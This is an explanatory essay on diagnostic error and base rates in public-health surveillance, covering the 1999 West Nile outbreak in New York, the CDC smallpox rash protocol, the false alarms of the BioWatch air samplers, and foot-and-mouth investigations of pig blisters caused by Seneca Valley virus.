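On 23 August, Deborah Asnis, an infectious disease specialist at Flushing Hospital in northern Queens, called the city health department about two men aged 60 and 75. Drexler (2002) recounts in *Secret Agents* that both had become too weak to move their limbs. Their spinal fluid suggested encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, but it doesn't usually cause such weakness. Asnis wondered about botulism, a form of food poisoning that causes paralysis, but Marci Layton, who ran the city's communicable disease bureau, thought it didn't fit. By Friday Asnis had four such patients, and a colleague knew of a fifth at another hospital. The whole city had logged nine reports of encephalitis in 1998.

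Layton visited the hospital the next day. The patients were strangers, but they lived within two miles of each other, and several were tanned, which suggested they had spent time outdoors, where mosquitoes could have bitten them. On Sunday she called John Roehrig, who headed the CDC branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, that studies viruses carried by insects and ticks. He doubted that such a virus was the cause, because these viruses rarely cause muscle weakness and nobody had reported an outbreak elsewhere in the Northeast.

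The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, gave a day-by-day chronology of the outbreak in *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000). According to GAO, CDC announced on 3 September 1999 that the patients' samples were positive for St. Louis encephalitis. The city began spraying insecticide and opened a public hotline the same day.

### Why the test gave a familiar name

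CDC's test detects antibodies, proteins the body makes to stick to an invader. The laboratory exposes a patient's blood or spinal fluid to material from a known virus and measures how much antibody sticks. St. Louis and West Nile are both flaviviruses, which have similar outer coats, so antibodies against one also stick to the other, though less strongly.

*West Nile Virus in the United States* (Roehrig, 2013) gives the results for four New York patients who turned out to have West Nile. All four tested positive for St. Louis encephalitis, but their antibodies reacted about three times as strongly with West Nile as with St. Louis. They also reacted more strongly with Japanese encephalitis, another close relative. Of the three viruses, only St. Louis was on the list the laboratory was using.

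The list was short because laboratories test a sample against the viruses of the patient's region. This is practical because, of about 70 flaviviruses, the few that cause encephalitis mostly live in different parts of the world. CDC told GAO that it had about 30 candidates to choose from and that West Nile had never appeared in the hemisphere. Other experts thought the choice reasonable. Roehrig also defends the regional list, arguing that a newly arrived virus will still trigger the test for its nearest local relative, as West Nile did. Testing against the list is therefore a good way to detect a flavivirus but a less reliable way to identify which one, for the same reason that a kit with no entry for frog *Brucella* could identify it as a harmless relative with great confidence.

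More testing didn't expose the mistake, because the extra tests couldn't rule out West Nile either. Roehrig recalls that the results of a more specific antibody test also fitted St. Louis encephalitis and excluded several other viruses, but not West Nile. (GAO's chronology lists the Fort Collins results as inconclusive on 17 September.) CDC also tried a genetic test, which it had made broad enough to catch every strain of St. Louis virus. *Expect the Unexpected* (2000), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, points out that such a broad test could confirm only that the virus was a flavivirus.

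The state laboratory in Albany, however, got a negative result from its own genetic test for St. Louis virus on 31 August and told CDC the next day. It kept getting negatives for two weeks. Those results were easy to explain away because laboratories rarely recover St. Louis virus even from patients who have the disease.

### Dead crows and healthy emus

Crows had been stumbling and dying in Queens since early summer. By 1 September the state's wildlife pathologist had examined about 400 dead birds without finding a common cause. Between 7 and 9 September, a cormorant, two Chilean flamingos and a pheasant died at the Bronx Zoo.

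Tracey McNamara, the zoo's head pathologist, found signs of encephalitis in the birds. In *Lessons Learned From the West Nile Virus Outbreak of 1999* (2000), she describes working out the cause partly from which animals were still healthy. The zoo's chickens and turkeys were well, so a poultry disease such as avian influenza was unlikely. Its emus were also well, which counted against eastern equine encephalitis, a local mosquito-borne virus that can kill exotic birds and is especially dangerous to emus. St. Louis encephalitis was a poor fit because American birds carry that virus without falling ill, and the dying birds were North and South American species. She therefore concluded that the virus was either a variant of a known one or entirely new.

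The state's public health veterinarian was also suspicious and, around 7 September, emailed colleagues in places where St. Louis encephalitis had occurred, asking whether birds had died there too. They all said no.

CDC staff reasoned that the patients had St. Louis encephalitis, which doesn't kill birds, so the birds must have had something else. McNamara thought it too much of a coincidence that birds and people had developed encephalitis in the same city in the same weeks. If one virus was responsible for both outbreaks, it probably wasn't St. Louis. The CDC staff were relying on the laboratory result, which was weaker evidence than the link between the outbreaks because the antibody test could not distinguish St. Louis from related viruses.

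Roehrig asked several leading experts, but none of them connected the dead birds to West Nile, because that virus wasn't thought to kill birds either. It had killed geese and storks in Israel in 1998, but nobody had published the findings. The dead birds were a reason to test for more viruses, but not to favour any particular one.

The Senate staff list three other clues that didn't fit St. Louis encephalitis: the muscle weakness, the absence of a wider outbreak of the disease that year, and the uneven laboratory results. Such clues are easy to dismiss one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that St. Louis encephalitis starts out a thousand times as likely as a virus new to the continent. An antibody test that comes up positive for either doesn't change those odds, however often the laboratory repeats it. Now suppose that each of the four clues is ten times as likely if the virus is new.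 One clue lowers the odds to a hundred to one, and anyone who sees only that clue can reasonably call it a coincidence. All four make a new virus ten times as likely as St. Louis encephalitis, provided the clues are independent.

In New York, different people had different clues. Doctors saw the patients' weakness, wildlife pathologists and zoo vets saw the birds, and the state laboratory had the negative genetic tests.

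### Two weeks from the zoo's call to the answer

McNamara called CDC on 9 September. The section chief in Fort Collins told her that his laboratory was the wrong place for exotic birds and suggested the Department of Agriculture's veterinary laboratory in Iowa. She called again and asked the secretary for submission forms. A CDC ecologist replied by email that he was willing to look at the samples, but a colleague advised him to check with the section chief first. The next day, city epidemiologists asked the same ecologist whether the bird deaths and the human cases could be related, and he said they were probably coincidental. McNamara summarized the response she got as "You are just dealing with a veterinary thing".

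On 13 September the ecologist visited the zoo to take blood from live birds. The zoo's head vet refused, not wanting to stress them further, and offered samples from dead birds. The ecologist said he couldn't test those because he was surveying live birds.

A hospital technologist with a suspicious culture has one reference laboratory to call, and that laboratory has a duty to answer, but McNamara had no equivalent. Health departments dealt with people and pets, agriculture departments with livestock, and environmental agencies with wildlife, but none of them covered zoo animals. The state's public health laboratory had already turned away the state's wildlife pathologist because it lacked the materials to test birds. Animal health officials learned about the human outbreak from news releases and weren't always included in the daily conference calls, which sometimes had more than a hundred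 participants. Layton did not hear until about 22 September that the wildlife pathologist had been finding encephalitis in dead birds.

The Iowa laboratory grew a virus from the birds on 14 September. Under an electron microscope it looked like a flavivirus or a member of a similar family, but tests for St. Louis encephalitis were negative and the laboratory didn't have what it needed to identify the virus further. CDC asked for a sample on Thursday 16 September, then recommended waiting until Monday to ship it so that it wouldn't be in transit over the weekend.

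By 23 September, CDC had identified the bird virus as West Nile or a very similar virus. Staff had also retested samples from four patients, this time against six flaviviruses, and found a strong reaction to West Nile. The Fort Collins laboratory was one of only two or three in the country with the material for a West Nile test, and it could have run one at the beginning of the month. Its director, Duane Gubler, later blamed "tunnel vision".

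CDC complained that GAO's draft overstated the birds' role in identifying the virus, because Ian Lipkin's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, was reaching the same conclusion from human brain tissue. On 24 September Lipkin reported that the virus was West Nile or Kunjin, its close Australian relative. GAO accepted the point but maintained that the animal evidence was critical to the timing. The chronology mostly supports GAO. State officials sent Lipkin the tissue partly because of their own negative tests, but they decided to do so at a meeting where they had just heard about the unidentified bird virus.

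CDC announced the finding in birds on 24 September and held back the human diagnosis until it had more genetic evidence. Newspapers reported the story the next day. On 27 September, CDC formally reclassified the human outbreak.

### What the wrong name changed

The Senate staff concluded that the consequences for public health would probably have been no different if CDC had named the virus correctly from the start. Roehrig goes further and calls the final identification "a formality". They are right about mosquito control. Doctors had no specific drug for either virus, and spraying was the best available response to both. In the toad example, an error in p mattered only if it moved the estimate across a threshold between two actions. There was no such threshold here, so the city could start spraying as an interim measure before anyone was certain which virus it was.

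It is less clear how many people the spraying protected. CDC's *Outbreak of West Nile-Like Viral Encephalitis* (1999) reports that nobody in New York fell ill after 11 September, when control measures reached the whole city. But most patients had fallen ill in August, and an expert quoted in PCT (2000), a pest-control trade magazine, found it hard to judge a measure that began after cases had peaked.

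Other decisions did depend on the diagnosis. Public notices had focused on the evening, when the main mosquito carrier of St. Louis encephalitis virus bites. Mosquitoes that bite by day can also carry West Nile virus, so health departments added a warning about them.

The misdiagnosis also affected who was counted as a patient. When CDC retested its samples for West Nile, 18 that had been borderline or negative for St. Louis encephalitis tested positive. The rush to confirm one disease may also have delayed other diagnoses. The state laboratory tested 95 patients with suspected viral infections and found that 16 had a different virus.

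Once the virus was identified as West Nile, officials responded who had had no reason to worry about St. Louis encephalitis, which was already present in much of the country. Agriculture officials looked for the virus in horses and found 25 cases on Long Island, nine of them fatal. Foreign governments restricted imports of horses and poultry. States along the Atlantic coast prepared for infected migratory birds, and by August 2000 infected birds had been found in five states besides New York.

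Calling it "a formality" also relies on hindsight. In mid-September, the alternative to St. Louis encephalitis was an unknown virus, and nobody could be sure that killing mosquitoes would be enough to stop it. A vet at the zoo had stuck himself with a needle while putting down a dying flamingo, and McNamara didn't know what precautions her staff needed. CDC suggested she stop examining dead birds until somebody had worked out the risk.

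The investigators had already avoided a more dangerous mistake. On 27 August, Asnis and Layton discussed giving the patients botulism antitoxin, since nothing else was working. CDC's botulism specialists agreed with Layton that botulism was unlikely. If they had decided otherwise, investigators would presumably have looked for contaminated food while mosquitoes continued to spread the virus. Mistaking West Nile virus for St. Louis encephalitis mostly didn't change the response, because mosquitoes spread both.

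### Watching the birds

CDC revised its case definition and laboratory procedures so that staff would not confuse the two viruses again. The federal health department set up a committee that included the agriculture and wildlife agencies, and New York gave animal health officials access to its disease-reporting network. CDC also paid for a surveillance group of more than 35 zoos. The journalist Watanabe describes the group as McNamara's idea.

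Health departments began to use birds as sentinels in two ways. One was to test the blood of live birds, either kept for the purpose or sampled. Chickens suit this because they can catch West Nile without becoming ill. The CDC survey that had left out the zoo's dead birds provided good evidence for the method. Komar, Panella and colleagues (2001), in *Serologic evidence for West Nile virus infection in birds*, found West Nile antibodies in 33 per cent of 430 birds and St. Louis antibodies in 0.5 per cent. Even a survey that tested only for St. Louis would have raised doubts about the diagnosis, because almost no birds would have tested positive during an apparent epidemic of a bird-borne virus.

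The other method was to count dead birds, which costs little because the public reports them. New York State received 17,339 reports in 1999, about a third of them for crows, according to Eidson, Komar and colleagues (2001), in *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus*. Laboratories confirmed the virus in 295 birds across three states. But *Dead bird surveillance as an early warning system for West Nile virus* (2001) cautions that the 1999 data can't show whether birds give advance warning of human cases. None of the birds that tested positive dated from before the first patients fell ill.

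There was better evidence the next summer. *Dead Bird Clusters as an Early Warning System for West Nile Virus* describes a simulation that looked for unusual clusters of dead bird reports in the city's data for 2000. The first was in northern Staten Island on 14 June, with 14 dead birds in a week when about five would be normal. Chance would produce a cluster that strong about six times in a hundred, so it was a reason to test birds and mosquitoes there rather than to spray. Three days later the cluster covered the whole island and the evidence was stronger. The first infected birds from the island were collected on 5 July, and the first human patient, who also lived there, fell ill on 20 July.

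## Smallpox alarms and the BioWatch air samplers

It made sense for health departments to follow up clusters of dead birds in 2000 because West Nile virus was already in New York, so it was bound to have caused some of them. Governments also watch for events that have not happened in decades, or have never happened. Nobody has caught smallpox naturally since 1977, and the American government's air samplers have run for years without detecting a biological attack. When the dangerous type is that rare, almost every alarm is false, even if the test is excellent.

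American agencies have dealt with this problem in two ways. For smallpox, doctors first narrow down which patients to test. For an airborne attack, the government tests the air every day, and officials work out afterwards what a positive result means.

### Sorting rashes before testing

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the CDC worried that somebody might bring smallpox back as a weapon. Few American doctors had seen a case, though most had seen chickenpox, the disease they were most likely to confuse with it. Chickenpox usually clears up by itself, but one case of smallpox would be a national emergency.

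CDC therefore wrote a protocol for any patient with a sudden, widespread rash of blisters or pus-filled spots. CDC's *Diagnosis and Evaluation* gives the current version, and its *Evaluating Patients for Smallpox* presents it as a flow chart. As a holding action, staff move the patient to an isolation room, put on masks, gloves and gowns, and tell the hospital's infection control team before anyone judges how likely smallpox is. Chickenpox also spreads through the air, so isolation is right for either disease, just as killing mosquitoes was right for either virus in New York.

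The doctor then checks the patient against three major criteria and five minor ones. The first major criterion is a fever, with other symptoms, in the days before the rash, and the other two concern the rash itself. The result puts the patient in one of three classes.

| Risk | Criteria met | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No fever before the rash, or a fever with no other major criterion and fewer than four minor ones | Treats the patient as usual, and tests for chickenpox if the diagnosis is uncertain |
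| Moderate | A fever and one other major criterion, or a fever and at least four minor ones | Urgently consults a specialist, tests for chickenpox and other likely causes, and starts treating the likeliest |
| High | All three major criteria | Urgently consults a specialist and alerts the health department, which arranges a smallpox test with CDC |

Doctors must report high-risk cases immediately, without waiting for laboratory results. If the patient does have smallpox, the health department can start looking for people the patient may have infected while the specimen is still on its way to a laboratory. A mistaken report takes some phone calls and a few hours of specialists' time.

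During the wait, the doctor should keep treating any other condition that seems likely, but should not send specimens for other laboratory tests until CDC has ruled out smallpox. CDC doesn't explain this ban, which is presumably meant to keep dangerous specimens out of hospital laboratories. In British Columbia, 17 people were exposed to *Brucella* during hospital laboratory work because nobody had suspected it.

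The protocol also covers moderate-risk patients whose tests find nothing. The doctor checks that the specimens were good enough to test and examines the patient again. If there is still no diagnosis, smallpox cannot be ruled out under the flow chart, so the patient moves up to high risk. The British Columbia laboratory had no such step when its machine failed to identify an organism.

### Why most patients don't get a smallpox test

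Testing every suspicious rash for smallpox may not be worthwhile, even though missing a case would do so much harm that the thresholds worked out for the toads seem to favor referral at tiny probabilities. When the dangerous type is rare, as with the Sydney toad calls, even a small error rate in the expert can make referral do more harm than good, and a false diagnosis of smallpox would do far more harm than the death of a frog.

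CDC restricts testing to patients who meet the clinical definition of smallpox because a positive result has a low predictive value when there is no known smallpox in the world. Positive predictive value, the share of people testing positive who have the disease, depends on the base rate as well as on the test.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10,000 patients have a rash that might be smallpox, and one of them has it. The test never misses a case and wrongly flags one in every thousand people without the disease. Only 20 of the patients, including the one with smallpox, meet all three major criteria.

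| | Test all 10,000 | Test only the 20 at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1 | 1 |
| False positives expected | 10 | 0.02 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 9 per cent | 98 per cent |

The laboratory uses the same test in both columns. The results differ because doctors have raised the probability of smallpox from one in 10,000 to one in 20 before the laboratory starts work. The world has had no real cases since 1977, and without the single case in the table, every positive result is false under either policy. Testing everyone would then produce about ten false diagnoses of smallpox, while testing only the 20 or so people at high risk would probably produce none.

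If the criteria wrongly class a patient with smallpox as low-risk, nobody tests that patient for it, and a case that universal testing would have caught is missed. CDC accepts some risk of this in exchange for far fewer false alarms. How good that tradeoff is depends on how often real smallpox cases meet the criteria.

CDC requires its own laboratory to confirm any initial positive from the Laboratory Response Network. In the example, if CDC tested everyone and repeated the positives using a second test with the same error rate, false positives would fall from ten per round of testing to about one per hundred rounds, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. A contaminated specimen would still be contaminated when retested. A close relative of the smallpox virus can also cause false positives on both tests if they detect something the whole family shares, as happened with the antibody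 tests for St. Louis encephalitis. CDC treats a result that identifies only the wider family as suggestive of smallpox's relatives in general and doesn't accept it as a diagnosis.

### How the protocol performed

CDC received 43 consultations about suspected smallpox between January 2002 and June 2004, according to *Development and experience with an algorithm to evaluate suspected smallpox cases* (2004). None of the patients was at high risk of smallpox, and 23 had chickenpox. One patient was still tested for smallpox. The paper reports that the protocol "worked well" and recommends it for other countries.

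That is about one consultation every three weeks, few enough for specialists to consider each properly. Laboratories had far less time for each sample in late 2001, when they were receiving powders and envelopes by the thousand. The protocol may have helped keep the number of consultations low, since doctors could use it to dismiss an unlikely case without calling CDC, but nobody knows how many would have called without it.

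The 43 patients were also an unusual group, because each had worried somebody enough to make a call. In *Performance of an algorithm for assessing smallpox risk among patients with rashes*, Hutchins, Sulemana and colleagues instead looked at everyone admitted to the emergency departments and wards of 12 hospitals in six states. They screened 26,747 patients with rash-like conditions, who made up 3.5 per cent of admissions. Only 89 had the kind of rash that the protocol covers. The study enrolled 73 of them, and doctors or study staff classed 72 as low risk, one as moderate risk and none as high risk. Fifty-five went home with a diagnosis of chickenpox or another illness caused by the same virus.

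Hutchins and colleagues call the protocol "highly specific", meaning it rarely raises a false alarm, but they base this on only 73 patients. If the protocol wrongly put 4 per cent of such patients at high risk, a study of this size would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding no such errors. But the rash is so rare, at 1.2 patients per 10,000 admissions, that even a 4 per cent error rate would mean only about five false high-risk cases per million admissions, which the health system could cope with if these hospitals are typical.

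Neither evaluation could measure misses, because none of the patients had smallpox. A rule that put every patient in the low-risk class would also have raised no false alarms, but it would miss every real case. CDC based its criteria on classic smallpox, which doctors who had treated the disease presumably described accurately. The evidence that the protocol would catch a new case comes from that old clinical experience, not from the 116 patients without smallpox.

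### From a filter to an "actionable result"

Doctors can use a rash to decide whom to test only after the rash appears. BioWatch, an air-sampling programme run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is meant to give earlier warning, so that people who have breathed in a dangerous organism can take medicine before they fall ill.

DHS set up BioWatch quickly, with the first samplers running within 80 days of the president's announcement in January 2003, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by GAO, the congressional watchdog. They covered 20 metropolitan areas, and DHS added about ten more in 2005. By 2015 the programme had some 600 samplers and cost nearly $87 million a year.

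A sampler draws air through a filter. Someone collects the filter by hand and takes it to a public health laboratory, where staff look for genetic material that matches any organism on a short list. If the first test is positive, they run more tests to verify the result. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a *BioWatch Actionable Result*, or BAR. The process takes 12 to 36 hours from when the organism reaches the filter.

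A BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR) can occur without an attack, because some of the organisms BioWatch tests for live naturally in American soil and water, and they or their relatives can end up on a filter. Before anyone acts on a BAR, the area's committee of public health officials, emergency services and others works with DHS to decide whether the result indicates a danger to the public and what to do about it.

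*BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2011) examines that decision. Officials have to judge whether an attack has taken place, whether to start handing out preventive medicine and to whom, whether people near the sampler should stay, leave or shelter indoors, and what to tell the public. At first they may know only which samplers were positive, what was found and what the weather was like. More samples and reports from hospitals can take another day or two. But preventive medicine may have to reach several million people within two or three days to work, so waiting for more evidence could use up much of that time.

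While they wait, they can take more samples, ask the police and intelligence agencies what they know, and begin to get medicines and staff ready. They can call off those preparations much more easily than they can take back an announcement that a city has been attacked.

### One hundred and forty-nine alarms

GAO counted 149 BARs from 2003 through 2014. Nobody linked any of them to an attack or to a threat to public health.

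The laboratory tests rarely produced unwanted positives, even though that looks like a dreadful record for an alarm. If 600 samplers each produced one filter a day for twelve years, laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters, with one BAR for every 18,000 or so. The real number was probably somewhat different, since the programme grew over the period, but most hospitals would still envy a diagnostic test with so few unwanted positives. BioWatch produced about twelve a year because it ran so many tests on air that contained no weapon.

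After 149 BARs without an attack, the chance that an attack causes the next one could still plausibly be as high as about 2 per cent, but is probably much lower. If, for illustration, an attack that BioWatch can detect happens once in 25 years and other causes produce twelve BARs a year, there are about 300 BARs from other causes for every one from an attack.

Odds of 300 to one against an attack are a poor basis for medicating a city, but a good reason to make some phone calls. Suppose the calls turn up several patients near the sampler with a matching illness, and that this is a hundred times more likely after an attack than by coincidence. The odds against an attack fall to three to one. Many officials would start treatment at that point, or well before it. The BAR alone cannot establish that there was an attack, but without it the same patients might have looked like a coincidence.

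### Were they false positives?

According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee, DHS did not consider the BARs false positives, because its tests had detected the DNA they were designed to detect. The committee disagreed, arguing that these were "BAR false positives" from an operational point of view because no bioterrorist attack had caused them.

DHS was using the phrase to answer whether the genetic material was on the filter, and the committee was using it to answer whether there had been an attack. A correct detection can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The antibody test in New York correctly found antibodies in the patients' blood, but CDC wrongly concluded that the patients had St. Louis encephalitis.

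DHS's argument covers only the match on a filter, but several other things must be true before a match justifies handing out medicine. The material must have come from the listed organism, and the committee pointed out that related species can share the sequence a test looks for. Somebody must have released the organism on purpose, or at least it must not be normally present in the air. People must also have been exposed to enough of it, in a form that can infect them.

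The department's distinction still helps whoever has to reduce the number of alarms. A better laboratory can prevent BARs caused by laboratory mistakes, but even a perfect one would report a bacterium that lives in local soil, and repeating the test would detect the same DNA again. GAO records that DHS adjusted the system to reduce false positives, whatever the department called the alarms.

The committee's definition is the right one, though, for the official who takes the phone call. That official has to decide whether to treat people and needs to know how often a BAR has meant that they needed treatment, which had never happened up to 2014.

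This had begun to affect officials' plans. Some told the committee that they would be unlikely to hand out preventive medicine because of a BAR alone, and would wait for patients to fall ill. That policy is sensible given the odds above, but it gives up most of BioWatch's purpose, which was to let officials act before there were any patients. The committee relied mainly on testimony and had only one written review of how a response had gone, so it could not say how common this attitude was or whether officials would hold to it when a BAR occurred.

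DHS made the judgement harder by withholding information from the people responsible for it. At first it was reluctant to tell state and local officials where the samplers in their own areas were. It also did not always tell them how accurate the tests were, so some laboratory directors were responsible for declaring a BAR without the means to evaluate the evidence. In 2005, when one set of samples tested positive but did not fully meet the criteria for a BAR, local officials heard about it from CDC four or five days later. The committee found that communication had improved since then but that "serious gaps" in trust remained.

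The missing figures matter because officials cannot estimate how likely an attack is after a positive result unless they know how often the test is positive when there is no attack. Because the error rate was secret, they could rely only on the system's track record, which was a series of false alarms.

BioWatch's misses are as hard to measure as those of the smallpox protocol. Because nobody can release a real biological weapon over a city to test the samplers, DHS relied on chamber tests, harmless substitutes and computer models. Its officials told GAO that the system could detect an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties. GAO found that DHS had never worked out how well the equipment would have to perform to detect an attack of that size, and that none of its modelling studies had combined the test results into an assessment of the whole system. GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable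 information about whether BioWatch would work, and so could not judge whether an upgrade was worth the money.

### Taking people out of the process

DHS's preferred upgrade was a "laboratory in a box" that would collect air, analyse it every four to six hours and send the results to officials over a network, without anyone having to fetch filters or run tests. DHS tested candidate machines in 2010 and 2011. It cancelled the purchase in April 2014, after difficulties in testing and an analysis that DHS interpreted as showing too little benefit for the cost.

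GAO then described what any later automatic system would have to do. Experts ranked recognition of genetic material as the most mature technology for such a system, but a system built on it would still have to minimize false positives, be sensitive enough, and run on a secure network.

One reason to be strict about false positives is the number of tests. A machine that reports every four to six hours gives four to six results a day, while a sampler with a daily filter gives one. If each result were as likely as before to be a BAR, twelve alarms a year would become about 50 to 75. The true increase might be smaller, because a patch of dust that sets off one test may well set off the next, and officials would treat the two as a single event. But an automatic system would still need a lower error rate per test to keep the number of alarms the same.

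Automation also removes a chance for someone to notice a problem. In the manual system, laboratory staff handle the sample, see the first result and verify it before they declare a BAR, and a director is responsible for the declaration. A machine can run its own second test, but staff can also ask a colleague whether there was building work next to the sampler that morning. Without checks by staff, officials would have to rely entirely on how well the machine had performed in trials, and DHS couldn't say how well even its existing system performed. The network is another weakness because officials need to know that the message they receive is the one the machine sent.

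Automation would save time, but the benefit is uncertain. GAO noted that the number of lives saved depends on how quickly others respond to a detection, which is largely outside DHS's control. If local officials intend to wait for patients to appear before acting, getting a result a day earlier would not speed up their response.

In 2018, DHS ended another attempt to improve BioWatch after deciding that the upgrade was neither technically feasible nor affordable. A planned replacement, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, was behind schedule by late 2021. GAO's main recommendation was that DHS establish what BioWatch could do before upgrading it. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

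### BioWatch in 2025 and 2026

BioWatch was still running in 2026, much as it had in 2003. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a funding notice, offered local agencies up to $10 million for field operations from May to July of that year. The notice describes a programme in more than 30 metropolitan areas whose operators collect filters after 24 hours and deliver them to a laboratory.

In 2025 the administration proposed to abolish DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which managed BioWatch, and divide up its work. The office had 223 staff in 2024 and 137 by the end of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. Congress then dismantled the office in the budget act for 2026, which gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency 84 million dollars for a "Biological Support Program". This is probably BioWatch under another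 name, as the sum is close to what BioWatch used to cost. The administration's budget request for 2027 would move the office's programmes again, to the agency that protects computer networks and infrastructure.

DHS is still interested in detectors. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reported in September that the department's science directorate wanted more test sites, more staff and new ideas from industry. That month, DHS also opened a prize competition for AI methods of identifying biological threats. A DHS adviser said that no single technology would solve the problem.

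In November The New York Times reported that BioWatch had never had a significant update and that attempts to modernise such devices had ended for lack of money. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) objected that the Times had judged the country's whole defence against biological attack by its air samplers. He also blamed Congress for holding DHS back, and DHS for failing to make its case. GAO attributes the cancellations more to the technology, which in 2018 did not offer enough improvement for its price.

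Mauroni suggests that the programme has survived so much criticism because, despite its flaws, it might one day identify an attack on a major city, and nobody wanted to be blamed for having closed it.

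## Pig blisters that could be foot-and-mouth disease

In 2020, American animal health officials investigated blisters on pigs 1,931 times to check for foot-and-mouth disease and never found it. Foot-and-mouth is a viral infection that spreads quickly among cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. The usual cause of the blisters was Seneca Valley virus, also called Senecavirus A, which belongs to the same family as the foot-and-mouth virus. Both viruses cause blisters on a pig's snout and feet, and nobody can tell the two diseases apart without a laboratory test.

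### A minor illness and a national emergency

Seneca Valley virus kills some newborn piglets, but adult pigs rarely die of it and their sores heal within about two weeks, according to the Center for Food Security and Public Health's *Senecavirus A* (2017). State animal health officials explain in NASAHO's *Recommendations from the Senecavirus A Working Group* (2017) that farmers don't have to report the virus itself and that trade continues.

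Foot-and-mouth disease calls for halting all animal movement and usually for killing the infected herd and some neighbouring ones. *Buffaloed in Brandenburg* (Eschbaumer, Staubach and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain culled 6.5 million animals in the 2001 epidemic, which did more than £8 billion of damage. Even an outbreak confined to one herd is expensive. When the virus turned up in a herd of 14 water buffalo outside Berlin in January 2025, the authorities killed the 11 that were still alive and 322 animals on four other farms, where they found no infection. Germany lost its international status as a country free of the disease, which most of the country regained after two months and the rest after three.

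A vet who mistakes foot-and-mouth disease for Seneca Valley virus lets trucks carry foot-and-mouth to other farms. The opposite mistake could lead to culling a herd that would have recovered in two weeks.

### From a blister to a diagnosis

*Recommendations for Swine with Potential Vesicular Disease* (2016), from the US Department of Agriculture's animal health agency (APHIS), sets out the American response, known as a foreign animal disease investigation. Government-accredited vets must immediately report every case of blisters in pigs to state or federal officials, whatever they think the cause is. The Canadian laboratory's rule for late blood cultures also applies whether or not anyone suspects the dangerous disease.

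The American Association of Swine Veterinarians (AASV) tells the vet to stay on the farm and stop all people, vehicles and animals from moving until officials give instructions. The North Dakota State Board of Animal Health also halts movement from the farm until the authorities decide otherwise. Officials then assign a foreign animal disease diagnostician to investigate.

The diagnostician takes two sets of samples. One goes to a regional laboratory that can test quickly for foot-and-mouth, and the other goes straight to the national Foreign Animal Disease Diagnostic Laboratory on Plum Island, New York. If the regional test is positive, the laboratory phones state and federal officials at once and the case moves up the queue at Plum Island. If it is negative, officials may use the result to decide whether the pigs can move, but the national laboratory still has to confirm it.

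AASV's *What's Your Diagnosis?* describes a case on two farms that had bought young sows from the same supplier. Seven to ten days after the delivery, 3 to 5 per cent of the animals had blisters on their snouts. A truckload of young pigs had left that morning for another state. The state vet warned officials there and asked the farmers not to move any more animals. The regional laboratory's test for foot-and-mouth came back negative in about six hours. Plum Island later ruled out every foreign disease on its list and found Seneca Valley virus.

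As the truck shows, a standstill can't bring back animals that left before anyone noticed a blister. But the duplicate samples give this system a safeguard that hospital laboratories lack. Plum Island already has them and will test them even if a regional laboratory rules out foot-and-mouth, whereas nobody reviews a hospital technologist's decision to rule out anthrax.

State officials still have to decide whether the pigs can move before the second result arrives. Some have released animals after a negative result from the regional laboratory, while others wait for Plum Island, according to AASV's *Seneca Valley Virus May Be Down But It's Not Out*. Early release shortens the standstill, but if the regional laboratory was wrong, infected pigs may be several farms away by the time anyone finds out.

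### When the wait is too long

Six hours without moving pigs is presumably only a nuisance for most farms. The delay is harder on slaughterhouses, which depend on a constant flow of pigs on tight delivery schedules. When blistered pigs turn up at a slaughterhouse, the 2016 guidance gives officials three options. They can quarantine the whole group alive until the results arrive. They can take samples, let the pigs that pass inspection go to slaughter, and hold every carcass and all the offal and blood. Or, if the diagnostician's findings support it, they can allow normal slaughter without testing.

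The second option works only while the plant has room to store the carcasses. In Wisconsin, officials carried out more than 500 investigations in 11 months. They used Plum Island for the testing, partly because the regional laboratory was so far from the slaughterhouse, and the results were slow to come back. The plant ran out of room and had orders to fill, so its owner sent the carcasses of blistered pigs for rendering, which turns them into fat and meal. Holding the carcasses is meant to keep both choices open until the result arrives, but here the results came too late to save the meat, so a negative one was worth little to the owner.

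The same problem can affect a whole plant. The Swine Health Information Center, an industry research body, describes a 2017 incident in which a slaughterhouse had to hold so many pigs for investigation that the holds threatened its operations.

The lookalike can also disrupt trade, even though no rule restricts it. The Ontario Animal Health Network (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Department of Agriculture withdrew export permission from an Ontario site that collects old sows for slaughter, after sores on its animals led to investigations at an American plant.

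### What happened when the lookalike became common

For decades these investigations were rare. *Seneca Valley Virus Disease in Pigs* (Vannucci) reports that the national veterinary laboratories documented about 20 samples of Seneca Valley virus from 1988 to 2012, fewer than one a year. In July 2015 the virus began causing outbreaks in large commercial herds. Laboratories reported more than 60 positive submissions in the first part of 2016, though some may have been repeat tests of the same herd.

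USDA APHIS's *Summary of Recent FAD Investigations* (2024) gives the number of investigations of blisters in pigs each year.

| Year | Investigations |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 13 |
| 2015 | 135 |
| 2016 | 438 |
| 2017 | 1,395 |
| 2018 | 1,592 |
| 2019 | 1,845 |
| 2020 | 1,931 |
| 2021 | 1,483 |
| 2022 | 1,352 |
| 2023 | 899 |

In total, the 11,083 investigations over ten years found no foot-and-mouth disease. In November 2015, AASV acknowledged that blisters were no longer as clear a sign of foot-and-mouth, but urged members to treat every case as a foreign disease until a laboratory had shown otherwise. It warned that complacency "could be devastating". The following year it published an article by the Swine Health Information Center that called "complacency or apathy in reporting" unacceptable. In June 2017 the state officials' assembly, NASAHO, worried that the industry might stop reporting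 cases if investigations kept ending in the same harmless diagnosis.

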